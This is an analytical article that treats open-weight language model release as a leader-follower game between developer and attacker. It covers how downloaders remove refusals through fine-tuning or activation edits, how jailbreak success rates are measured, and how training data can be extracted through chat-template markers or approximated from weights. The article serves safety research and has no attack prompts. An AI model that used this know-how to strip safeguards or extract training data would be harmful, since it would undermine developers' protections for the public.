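# White-box access to open-weight language models as full observation of safety training

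## Open-weight release and the leader-follower game

An open-weight language model is one whose learned parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before release, the developer normally trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The results of this safety training are stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model receives them in full. In game theory, a contest where one side publicly commits to a move and the other then responds is called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets where a leading firm moves first. Open release looks like such a game, with the developer as leader and a perfectly informed attacker as follower. Whether it is one depends on what the weights contain, what a downloader can do with them, and what the game assumes.

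### Weights and safety training

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by large matrices, whose entries make up most of the model's weights. The intermediate vectors are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again. The weights, usually written θ, and the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the layers, together determine how the model computes its outputs.

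Open-weight models are not necessarily open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and that some attach restrictive licences. A downloader therefore has the trained model but often doesn't know exactly how it was trained.

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the base model, which predicts text and does not consistently refuse requests. Later stages train it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, for instance by adjusting the weights until refusals become the more probable answers to a set of dangerous questions. Safety training usually leaves the architecture the same and changes only the weights. In that case, if θ₀ denotes the weights just before safety training and θ the weights after it, the difference θ − θ₀ is the entire change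 that safety training made to the model.

How that difference spreads over the weights depends on the training method. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that when training can adjust every weight, the change in most layers has a high "stable rank", which means roughly that it runs in many independent directions. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrix and adds the product of two thin ones, which limits the change to a few directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, training sets 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

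Safety training can change a model's behaviour more narrowly than it changes the weights. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training at the time took a shortcut, because it needed to alter the model's probabilities only for the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal either begins or does not. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) looks for safety in the weight matrices by setting chosen neurons to zero, or removing chosen ranks from a matrix, and identifying the removals that greatly change safety behaviour but hardly affect general ability.

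### Four powers of a downloader

Security researchers classify access by how much of a system a person can reach. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study outputs. This is roughly what a customer gets through an API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a hosted model. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). Gradients show how much a small change in each number used in a computation would change the result. Downloading a model gives white-box access, and its four parts affect the leader-follower game in different ways.

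*Reading the weights* lets a person compute any activation or gradient, and compare θ with the base model if the developer has published that too. A developer can allow this without giving out a copy of the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes an arrangement in which auditors can run any procedure on a model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters.

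*Controlling how the model runs* depends on controlling the software around it. An API provider filters inputs and outputs whether or not the user wants it to. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can usefully publish such filters alongside the weights, but that anyone who holds the model can trivially disable them. The downloader's code can also stop the computation at any layer, overwrite an activation and let the computation continue, without changing the stored weights.

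*Changing the weights* means fine-tuning the model on new examples or editing its matrices directly, then saving the result and perhaps sharing it. Some providers sell a restricted form of this access. The *International AI Safety Report* lists GPT-5 among the models that customers could fine-tune through an API, where the provider still holds the weights and can close the account. With open weights, no one can cut off a user in this way, and *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) notes that public sites already host thousands of variants with the refusals removed.

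Anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware can make unlimited, unrecorded trials. An API user can also try many prompts, but the provider can log them and ban the user. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, observes that a model on private hardware has no account, no logging and no provider able to withdraw access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the developer also cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. The admission is notable because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open-weight models itself.

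"Unlimited" here means only that no other party sets a limit. Hardware still limits use, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. *Guardrails Under Test* considers size a weaker safeguard, because someone with the means could strip the safety training from a frontier model and serve it from a permissive jurisdiction to anyone with an account.

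Attacks use different combinations of these powers. Muhamed and colleagues list what three attacks on refusal each require. All three read the weights, two modify activations while the model runs, one modifies the weights, and two search iteratively for something that works. None of the three needs every power, so a claim about what "white-box attackers" can do is often less informative than it seems.

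### The game

Let Θ be the set of models that the developer could release and A the set of replies open to the attacker. The developer's move is some θ in Θ. The attacker's reply is some a in A, for example a particular wording of a request. Both players' payoffs depend on both choices. Write U(θ, a) for what the attacker gains and H(θ, a) for the harm that follows, which the developer wants to keep low. The attacker sees θ and then plays a best response, the reply with the highest payoff against that θ:

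b(θ) = the a in A that maximises U(θ, a)

The developer, who knows that this will happen, solves a different problem:

choose the θ in Θ that minimises H(θ, b(θ))

Θ should contain only models useful enough to be worth releasing, because otherwise a developer could reduce harm to zero by publishing a model that cannot do anything. The definition also has to specify how the attacker chooses between equally good replies. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011), which is about airport checkpoints and air marshals, follows the usual convention that an indifferent attacker picks the reply the defender prefers. The paper uses this convention to keep the solution well defined, but a cautious developer might assume that the attacker breaks ties against the developer.

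If the attacker wants exactly what the developer fears, U and H coincide, ties no longer matter, and the developer's problem becomes a minimum over θ of a maximum over a. A well-known case in machine learning is a neural network classifier whose inputs can each be altered within a small fixed distance. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) models this as a game in which the leader chooses the network's weights to minimize expected loss on the worst permitted inputs, and the follower alters the inputs. The paper proves that this game has an equilibrium for networks of a given structure, and that the equilibrium network is the one that adversarial training, which trains on such worst-case inputs, aims to find.

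The leader's and follower's payoffs generally differ. An attacker may care about the resources an attack takes, and Muhamed and colleagues model an attacker who wants to remove refusals while keeping the language model's abilities intact. Korzhyk and colleagues do not assume that one side's loss is the other's gain, and they also let the leader commit to a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over definite moves.

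The developer's best choice of model to release depends on how the attacker will respond. Suppose the developer can release model 1 or model 2, and the attacker has two possible attacks. The first attack does 2 units of harm against model 1 and 5 against model 2, while the second does 9 and 6. A developer who tests only the first attack will prefer model 1. But an attacker who can see which model was released and wants to do as much harm as possible will use the second attack, doing 9 units of harm with model 1 or 6 with model 2. The developer should therefore release model 2.

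OpenAI faced a practical version of this problem before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) criticises measuring how often an open-weight model refuses unsafe prompts, because this tests the model as released, while determined attackers may fine-tune it first. OpenAI therefore tried to estimate the worst an adversary could do with the model, which amounts to working out b(θ) in advance. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, OpenAI reported that the versions it had adversarially fine-tuned did not reach its high capability thresholds.

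### Attack success rate as a stand-in for harm

Experiments seldom measure H. They instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests for which a human or automated judge finds that the model complied.

A model can comply with a request labelled harmful without causing harm. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined the 160 "harmful" requests of one large evaluation and found among them a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities. Even a dangerous request may get a worthless answer. *Guardrails Under Test* instead examines uplift, which is how much the model provides beyond what a person could assemble from public sources, and a confident but nonsensical answer provides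 no uplift. A low success rate can also be misleading. Muhamed and colleagues warn that a defence can lower the rate simply by badly damaging the model, and they test general ability as well.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many tries it gets per request. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison gave one attack method that many tries per request and its rival only one, then reported success rates of 89% and 31%. They also sampled 50 answers to each of the 160 unaltered requests from a small Llama 2 model, at a setting that makes its output very random. With no other attack, the success rate reached 83%. The many-tries rate may well be the relevant one for someone who downloads a model and can try without limit, but it isn't comparable with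 a single-try rate.

The judge's mistakes also distort the measured success rate. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and f the share of failures that it marks as successes. The expected measured rate is tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system. Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false success in K independent tries as 1 − (1 − f)^K, which is 64% for f = 2% and K = 50. Answers that help only partially are another difficulty. In its two-way comparison of judges, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) groups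 answers that human raters marked as partially successful with the full successes.

The measure is still useful despite these problems. If a rate rises from a few per cent of requests to nearly all of them, with the same requests, judge and number of tries, judge error is unlikely to explain the change. Small differences between separate studies are much less reliable.

### Five premises

The claim that open release is a Stackelberg game with a perfectly informed attacker needs all of the following:

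1. ORDER: the developer moves once, first and irrevocably.
2. OBSERVATION: the attacker sees the whole move.
3. RESPONSE: the attacker finds the best reply.
4. MOVES: the attacker's replies leave the developer's move in place.
5. FORESIGHT: the developer knows the attacker's options and aims when choosing.

Under ORDER, the developer cannot choose θ again once a is known, because nobody can recall published weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that once the models are out, the company can neither add mitigations nor revoke access.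 Hosting sites can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report* considers a real barrier to casual misusers, but other copies survive.

OBSERVATION lets the attacker's reply depend on every entry of θ. It covers the weights but not the training data, the code or the developer's internal test results, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* classes separately as "outside-the-box" access. RESPONSE is a further assumption, because an attacker with every weight could still fail to solve for b(θ) and choose a poor attack.

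MOVES limits what A may contain. The attacker can send the model any text, as often as the hardware allows, but must run the model as the developer released it. Gao and colleagues build this limit into their game, where the follower can alter inputs but not the network. MOVES therefore excludes tampering, which is any change to the released weights or to the model's internal computation. Researchers who work on tamper-resistant training, which is meant to keep safeguards working after such changes, assume a larger A.

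The leader needs to know more about its opponent than the follower does. The defender, who leads, must know the attacker's payoffs to predict the attacker's response. As Korzhyk and colleagues explain, an attacker who has observed the defender's commitment does not need to know the defender's payoffs.

Each premise can fail separately, and some failures raise the harm while others lower it. In the version of the game where the attacker's goal is to maximise harm, an attacker who sees only part of θ, or sees all of it but replies badly, does at most the harm that the game predicts for that model. An attacker with replies outside A may do more. A developer who misjudges the attacker's options may release model 1 and suffer 9 units of harm when 6 was attainable, while a developer who could revise θ after seeing the attack might do better than the game allows.

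## What observing a commitment is worth

The OBSERVATION premise holds that the attacker sees the developer's whole move. This is ambiguous when a leader randomises, because the follower might see either the leader's probabilities or the resulting choice. A leader can lose much more in one case than in the other.

### The probabilities and the draw

A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to definite moves, or pure strategies. The best-known applications of Stackelberg games use mixed strategies. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to randomise where they put checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs, and the US air marshals have used a similar one, IRIS, to choose flights. Korzhyk and colleagues state the assumption behind both programs, which is that the security forces commit to a randomised strategy and attackers respond after observing it. Someone who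 watches the airport for a month may learn that dogs patrol a certain terminal on half of all mornings, but still won't know whether the dogs will be there tomorrow.

Suppose the police have one dog team for two equally attractive airport terminals, and toss a coin each morning to decide where to send it. An attacker who knows about the coin toss but not its result still meets the dogs half the time, while one who can see where the dogs are before choosing a terminal always avoids them.

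Committing to a mixed strategy is different from choosing a pure strategy at random and then committing to it. As Conitzer explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016), in the second case the follower sees which strategy was chosen before replying. Randomising then gains the leader nothing, because committing to the best pure strategy would do at least as well.

A downloaded model is a result in this sense. The developer may have chosen at random between two ways of training refusals, and training itself uses random numbers, for instance to shuffle the examples. But the file holds one particular θ, and the attacker can respond to it without knowing what else the developer might have released. An airport attacker has a harder task, because he must estimate the leader's probabilities from a limited number of observations, like the followers in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*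 (2019), and even a perfect estimate would not reveal the next patrol.

### Two safeguards and two attacks

A small example shows how much the difference can matter. A developer can release a model with safeguard A or safeguard B, and an attacker can use attack a or attack b. The table gives the probability that each attack succeeds.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a | 0.9 | 0.1 |
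| Attack b | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The attacker's only goal is a high number and the developer's is a low one, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses.

Suppose first that the attacker sees which safeguard the developer released. The attacker's best choice against A is attack a, which succeeds with probability 0.9. The best choice against B is attack b, which succeeds with probability 0.8. The developer should therefore release B, which limits the harm to 0.8. Choosing between A and B by coin toss would raise the average harm to 0.85.

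Now let the attacker know only the probabilities. If the developer uses A with probability p, the two attacks succeed with these probabilities:

attack a: 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

attack b: 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

The attacker uses whichever attack is more likely to succeed. Raising p helps attack a and hurts attack b, so the attacker's best chance of success is lowest where the two attacks are equally likely to succeed. That happens at p = 1/2, where each succeeds with probability 0.5. At p = 0.4 the attacker would choose b and succeed with probability 0.56, and at p = 0.6 the attacker would choose a and succeed with probability 0.58.

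The result is the same if the two sides move simultaneously and the attacker doesn't know the probabilities. An attacker who uses a with probability 3/7 and b with probability 4/7 succeeds half the time against either safeguard, so the developer cannot push the harm below 0.5, and the developer's even mix stops the attacker from getting more. Neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that the results with and without knowledge of the probabilities match in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

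In the earlier notation, with σ for a mixed strategy over the models in Θ and H(σ, a) for the average harm under it, the general inequality is:

min over σ of max over a of H(σ, a) ≤ min over θ of max over a of H(θ, a)

The left side is the harm when the attacker sees only the probabilities, and the right side is the harm when the attacker sees the released model. The inequality holds because every definite move is also a mixed strategy that puts probability 1 on that move, so the developer on the left has every option available on the right and possibly more. In the example, the two sides are 0.5 and 0.8, so letting the attacker see the draw increases the harm by 0.3.

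The difference can also be zero. Suppose the developer must choose between B and a safeguard C, against which attack a succeeds with probability 0.3 and attack b with probability 0.4. Visibility helps the attacker when different safeguards fail to different attacks, but here the attacker would use b against either safeguard, so knowing which one was released doesn't help. The developer should choose C, and the harm is 0.4 whether or not the attacker can see the choice. *2 × 2 Zero-Sum Games with Commitments and Noisy Observations* (Sun, Perlaza and Jean-Marie, 2022) proves that in games of this size, seeing the draw helps the follower only if the game has a unique equilibrium and both sides randomise in it.

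Their main subject is a follower who knows the leader's probabilities and also gets an unreliable signal of the draw. They show that the outcome then always lies between the two sides of the inequality. Suppose that in the two-safeguard game the signal names the right safeguard with probability q, where q is at least one half. The developer's best plan is to use A with probability 1 − q. A signal of "A" then leaves the attacker exactly unsure which safeguard is in place, because a true signal of A and a false one are equally likely. The attacker does no better by heeding the signal than by always using attack b, and the harm is:

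0.8 − 0.6(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

This runs from 0.5 when the signal is worthless to 0.8 when it is perfect.

A hosted model can be in the middle of this range. Suppose a provider picks a safeguard at random and gives customers only black-box access. If their probing identifies the safeguard nine times in ten, the harm is already 0.74, and publishing the weights would add only 0.06. The harm that white-box access adds therefore depends on how much an attacker could have worked out without it.

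### Random sampling of outputs

The software that runs a language model normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. This randomness doesn't serve the same purpose as the airport's coin when the attacker runs the model.

A mixed strategy protects the developer because the attacker has to choose an attack without knowing which safeguard is in place. Sampling the model's outputs happens after that choice, so it makes the result of a single attempt uncertain without making the attack harder to choose. The 0.8 in the table could already be an average over many sampled answers, and an attacker who has the model with safeguard B would still know that b is the better attack.

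The attacker also controls the sampling. At the airport, the police toss the coin and keep the result secret, but when a model runs on the attacker's computer, the attacker's own software draws the random numbers. The attacker can always choose the most probable token, or reuse the same random numbers to repeat a run exactly. The attacker can also calculate the probability of a particular answer without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

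Suppose the developer puts both safeguards into one release to get around this, with code that picks A or B at random at the start of each conversation. On the developer's own servers, either attack would succeed half the time on a first attempt. An attacker with a private copy can make the code pick A every time and then use attack a, which succeeds with probability 0.9. That is worse for the developer than publishing B alone. Even without changing the code, an attacker can repeat attack a, and if the attempts are independent, five of them give a 97% chance of at least one success.

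The random draw stays hidden from an attacker if someone else runs the model. A company may build a product on an open-weight model, choose its own random settings and filters, and keep them on its servers. Someone attacking that product can study the public weights θ for as long as they like, but they don't control the company's random numbers.

### When being seen helps the leader

In a zero-sum game, a leader never benefits from being observed. A leader can benefit in other games, including an example that Korzhyk and colleagues use. The leader chooses Up or Down, and the follower chooses Left or Right. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

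| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects Up and plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower prefers Right and the leader gets 2. The commitment has to be binding. Conitzer notes that merely announcing Down would fail, because the leader would still want to switch to Up and the follower would expect that.

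The leader does better still by committing to probabilities. If the leader plays Up and Down with equal probability, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right. Under the usual convention the follower picks Right, and the leader gets 2.5 on average. If the follower could see which action was drawn, it would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and the leader would average only 1.5. A leader whose draw is visible should therefore always play Down and get 2, which is half a point less than the best mixed commitment gives but more than the leader gets with no commitment.

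A developer can benefit in this way only if the attacker cares about something besides doing harm, such as the cost of mounting an attack, an example Korzhyk and colleagues give. Some attackers may not try if they can see that a safeguard would be expensive to defeat, while an equally strong safeguard that nobody can inspect may not deter them. There is no such benefit if the attacker's gain is exactly the developer's loss. Conitzer's example is rock-paper-scissors, where it is a bad idea to commit to rock and tell your opponent.

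The 2.5 also depends on the indifferent follower playing Right. If the follower plays Left, the leader's average falls to 0.5. The leader can remove the tie by playing Down with probability 0.51, which makes Right strictly better for the follower and gives the leader 2.49. But the follower then gains only 0.02 by choosing Right over Left, and the leader loses 2 points if the follower chooses Left. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that for almost all payoffs in a finite game, the leader's best commitment is unique. It is either a pure strategy to which the follower has a single best reply or, as here, a mixed strategy to which the follower has another equally good reply that would leave the leader worse off.

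Open release avoids this problem because the developer can only commit to a definite model. Exact ties between the attacker's best replies should therefore be rare, so the convention for breaking them matters less than it does for patrols. Zero-sum games also avoid the problem. Against the even mix of A and B, the attacker is indifferent between the attacks, but both do the same harm, so it doesn't matter which one the attacker chooses.

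### When the two kinds of strategy coincide

Korzhyk and colleagues asked what police should do when they don't know whether attackers watch them. If attackers watch, the police should use the best mixed strategy to commit to, called a Stackelberg strategy. If attackers don't watch, the game is closer to simultaneous play, and the police might want a Nash equilibrium strategy instead. In the game above, the Stackelberg strategy is an even mix and the Nash strategy is Up.

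In a class of models called security games, the defender assigns guards to targets and the attacker picks one target. Guarding a target makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker. The paper proves that every Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy if a guard who can cover some set of targets can also cover any smaller part of that set. This condition holds at the Los Angeles airport, where each patrol covers one terminal, but not for air marshals, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back. The Nash equilibria are also interchangeable, so the defender doesn't risk choosing a strategy from the wrong one.

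One of the paper's examples shows how the result can fail. A single guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 together or two other targets that the attacker never wants. If the guard always covers targets 1 and 2, the attacker prefers target 2 and the defender's payoff is −2. If the guard covers them only half the time, the attacker becomes willing to attack target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. The defender would like to commit to this, but in simultaneous play it has no reason to move the guard to targets that nobody attacks, so the guard stays on targets 1 and 2 and the defender gets −2.

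When the attacker could hit only one target, few games had a Stackelberg strategy that was not also a Nash strategy. In tests of 1,000 random games for each of many settings, the share was below 6% when guards had to cover two or three targets at a time. The strategies differed much more often when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once.

These results compare an attacker who knows the defender's probabilities with one who doesn't. They don't cover an attacker who sees today's patrol, and Korzhyk and colleagues specifically warn against confusing that attacker with one who knows only the probabilities. The results therefore don't show that a developer can ignore whether attackers see the weights. In the two-safeguard game, too, the even mix is both the Stackelberg and the Nash strategy, and knowing the probabilities doesn't help the attacker, but knowing the outcome of the draw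 raises the harm from 0.5 to 0.8.

The researchers point out that an attacker who observes the defender's strategy doesn't need to know the defender's payoffs, and this does carry over fully to open-weight models. In simultaneous play, the follower would need those payoffs to predict the leader's move, and the researchers suspect this is one reason practical systems use the Stackelberg model. Someone who downloads a model can likewise test attacks against it without knowing which harms worried the developer most or why the developer preferred one safeguard to another.

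### Noisy observation

Economists have argued about whether a first mover keeps its advantage when the other side sees the move imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example, in which each side can play S, the Stackelberg move, or C, the move it would make if both sides moved simultaneously.

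| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

With perfect observation, the follower copies the leader, so the leader plays S and gets 5. In simultaneous play, C is always better for the leader, so both sides play C and the leader gets 4, which is 1 less than with perfect observation.

Now suppose the follower's signal is right 99% of the time. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is then the one where both play C, as if the follower had seen nothing. The leader can't play S for certain in equilibrium, because the follower would treat any signal of C as an error and play S regardless, and the leader could then get 6 by switching to C. The same argument works for any amount of noise, however small.

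Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on considering only pure strategies. The noisy game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. In the example, the leader plays S with probability 0.99. A signal of C is then equally likely to be an error about S or a correct report of C, so the follower is indifferent and can randomise. If the follower plays S after about 49% of C signals and after every S signal, the leader is indifferent too. The leader's average payoff is about 4.99, so the leader keeps almost all of the advantage. According to Turocy's calculations, an equilibrium of this kind exists whenever the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

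Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on students playing a similar game for money. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Followers mostly treated the signal as true, and leaders learned to rely on that. Bagwell's prediction fit inexperienced players fairly well with 10% noise, but experienced players ended up closer to van Damme and Hurkens's prediction.

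Neither result matters much for published weights. The downloader's copy of θ matches the developer's bit for bit, and a checksum, a short number computed from the file, can confirm it. Both sides of this debate agree that the leader can obtain the Stackelberg outcome when the signal is never wrong. Attackers with an exact copy may still misread what the weights do, but that is a separate problem.

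The debate also concerns a leader who wants to be observed. The developer in the two-safeguard game would rather not be observed, so noise would help. The result also changes smoothly as accuracy becomes perfect, since the formula 0.2 + 0.6q gives 0.794 at 99% accuracy and 0.8 at 100%. A developer who hopes to deter attackers by showing them a strong safeguard is closer to Bagwell's leader and benefits from the copies being exact.

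The cost of observation can matter as well as its accuracy. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's move gives the same equilibrium payoffs as if nobody could observe it. A follower who is already sure of the leader's move won't pay to check it, and the leader can exploit that. But someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model has to download it anyway, so getting the weights adds no cost, though analysing them may still be expensive.

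### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long designed for an opponent who knows the system. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not need to be secret, even from the enemy. Only the key, a short piece of information that the correspondents share and can change, has to stay hidden. Security researchers now apply this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, well beyond ciphers. When they test a defence, they assume that the attacker knows how it works.

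The principle depends on the same distinction between probabilities and draws. A user of a modern cipher may draw a key uniformly at random from 2^128 possibilities. The enemy knows the method and the distribution but not which key was drawn, so has almost no chance of guessing it. The cipher's designers can publish everything else because the key stays secret.

An ordinary open-weight model has no such key, because all of θ is public. The developer could encrypt part of the model or lock some abilities behind a password, but the intended users would then need the key or password. A cipher's intended readers can share a key that the enemy lacks, but an open release is intended for the general public, which includes the attacker. A lock could still protect abilities reserved for a few trusted users, though those abilities would not be part of the open release for everyone else.

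Developers are right to follow Kerckhoffs's principle in testing and judge a safeguard for an open-weight model by how well it works against someone who has read it. But publishing a safeguard can still increase harm. A developer who follows the principle should choose Safeguard B, and the harm is still 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a developer who can keep the draw hidden.

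## What the weights reveal about safety training

Observing safety training could mean seeing the trained model, the process that produced it, or the developer's aims. The process includes the training examples, the reward signals, the prompts testers used to look for weaknesses, and the versions the developer discarded. The aims are the harms the developer wanted to prevent and how much usefulness it would give up to prevent them. A downloader gets the whole model, which is all the OBSERVATION premise requires, but has to infer the process and the aims unless the developer publishes them.

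### Open weights and open recipes

Some developers also publish their training process. *Puro-2B* (2026) distinguishes open-weight releases, such as the Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, from "open-recipe" releases. Open-recipe releases also include the training code, the training data or a way to reconstruct it, and enough settings and intermediate results for others to inspect and repeat the training.

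The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2 with its full training data. After pretraining, the developers trained it on 939,000 questions with answers to imitate, then on 378,000 examples of preferred and rejected answers, and finally on 29,900 problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers can search these examples to find which requests OLMo 2 was taught to refuse, whereas with a Llama model they can only question it or study its weights.

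Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 releases on 24 requirements for disclosing how developers pretrained a model. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 of them on average and never more than 10, while the 14 open-source releases averaged 16.07 and never met fewer than 14. No open-weight release provided training code or replicable data, while every open-source release did, but this difference is partly by definition because Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data to sort the releases. Disclosure didn't reliably improve over time. In 24 comparisons of successive releases from the same family, the score fell 11 times and rose six. The audit covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show how much developers disclose about their refusal data.

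### Extracting training examples

Chat models are trained with a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where the user's message and the model's answer begin. Developers typically introduce these markers only after pretraining, so Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that the opening markers alone might prompt a model to reproduce the training data that contained them. They gave OLMo 2 a marker for the start of a text and a marker that opens the user's turn, then had the model generate both the question and the answer. This is easy for someone who runs the model privately and controls the template. API providers normally add the template themselves, so the attack does not directly apply to closed models.

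The researchers chose OLMo 2 because they could check the results against its published data. They converted every generated text and all 939,000 question-and-answer examples into embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning, and found the example closest to each generated text. They counted a similarity of at least 0.95 as a match, a threshold they chose by reading samples. One generated arithmetic question differed from a training example mainly in its wrong answer options. The two had an embedding similarity of 0.986, but a character-by-character comparison gave 0.699, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching would miss at least 90% of what can be extracted.

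Even loosely related texts can have high embedding similarity, so these scores should be interpreted with care. Texts that OLMo 2 generated from the start marker alone had an average similarity of 0.857 to their nearest training example, compared with 0.892 when the researchers added the user marker. Across a million generated texts, the model reproduced some training examples much more closely than others, especially those that resembled pretraining material or appeared in several versions. An unusual refusal example that appeared only once would probably be harder to recover.

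To test whether the extracted data was useful, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 extracted samples, filtered with Google's Gemini 2.5. They trained another copy on the original data. The two copies scored almost the same on a broad test of exam questions (0.605 with the extracted data against 0.612 with the original) and on reading comprehension (0.592 against 0.595). The copy trained on extracted data did better on school mathematics (0.785 against 0.738) but worse on harder mathematics (0.171 against 0.208) and on following precise instructions (0.503 against 0.662). None of the eight tests measured whether the model refused harmful requests. Barbero and colleagues use "alignment data" for any data that developers select to improve behaviour or skills, including mathematics, so their result doesn't show that an outsider can recover safety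 training in particular.

The researchers also extracted data from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of training it to imitate given ones. They expected this to cause less memorisation, but Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained this way on mathematics problems, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. They then trained a Qwen base model on 57,000 problems, extracted the same number from the trained model, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. The second model did about as well as the first on four mathematics benchmarks. In mathematics the extracted answer is enough to decide the reward, but in safety training the reward often depends on a judgement about whether an answer was acceptable, and a list of recovered requests would not include those judgements.

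### Building a substitute dataset

An attacker can also work from the weights themselves. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, assumed that someone has a model from before fine-tuning, θ₀, and the final model, θ, but none of the fine-tuning data. Their method, SELECT, searches a large collection of public text for a set that would have moved the weights in the same direction. If g(x) is the direction in which training on text x would move θ₀, the method looks for the set B of a given size that maximises:

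sum over x in B of g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

The dot product is large when the combined training step points from the old weights towards the new ones. SELECT adds texts to the set one at a time, taking into account those already chosen. Simply taking the texts with the highest individual scores tends to produce near-duplicates, and did worse than random selection in the researchers' main tests. Because the best direction can change during training, SELECT also computes g(x) at several points on the straight line between θ₀ and θ. To save computation, it uses only the last layer's gradients.

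The main tests used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which the researchers had fine-tuned to classify texts. SELECT chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the fine-tuned model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new classifier on these labelled passages. The table compares its accuracy with that of classifiers trained on randomly chosen passages and on the original data.

| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Original data |
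|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

They also tested Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned on web documents, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the 3-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 3.3 with random selection, 2.3 with SELECT and 2.0 with the original data.

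The substitute data resembled the original much more in its training effect than in its text. Wikipedia passages can teach a model to sort news stories, even though they are not news stories themselves. On the news task, Morris and colleagues measured the distance between the embeddings of the chosen texts and those of the real ones. It was 1.11 for random passages, 1.07 for passages chosen by SELECT, and 0.685 when real training examples were used instead.

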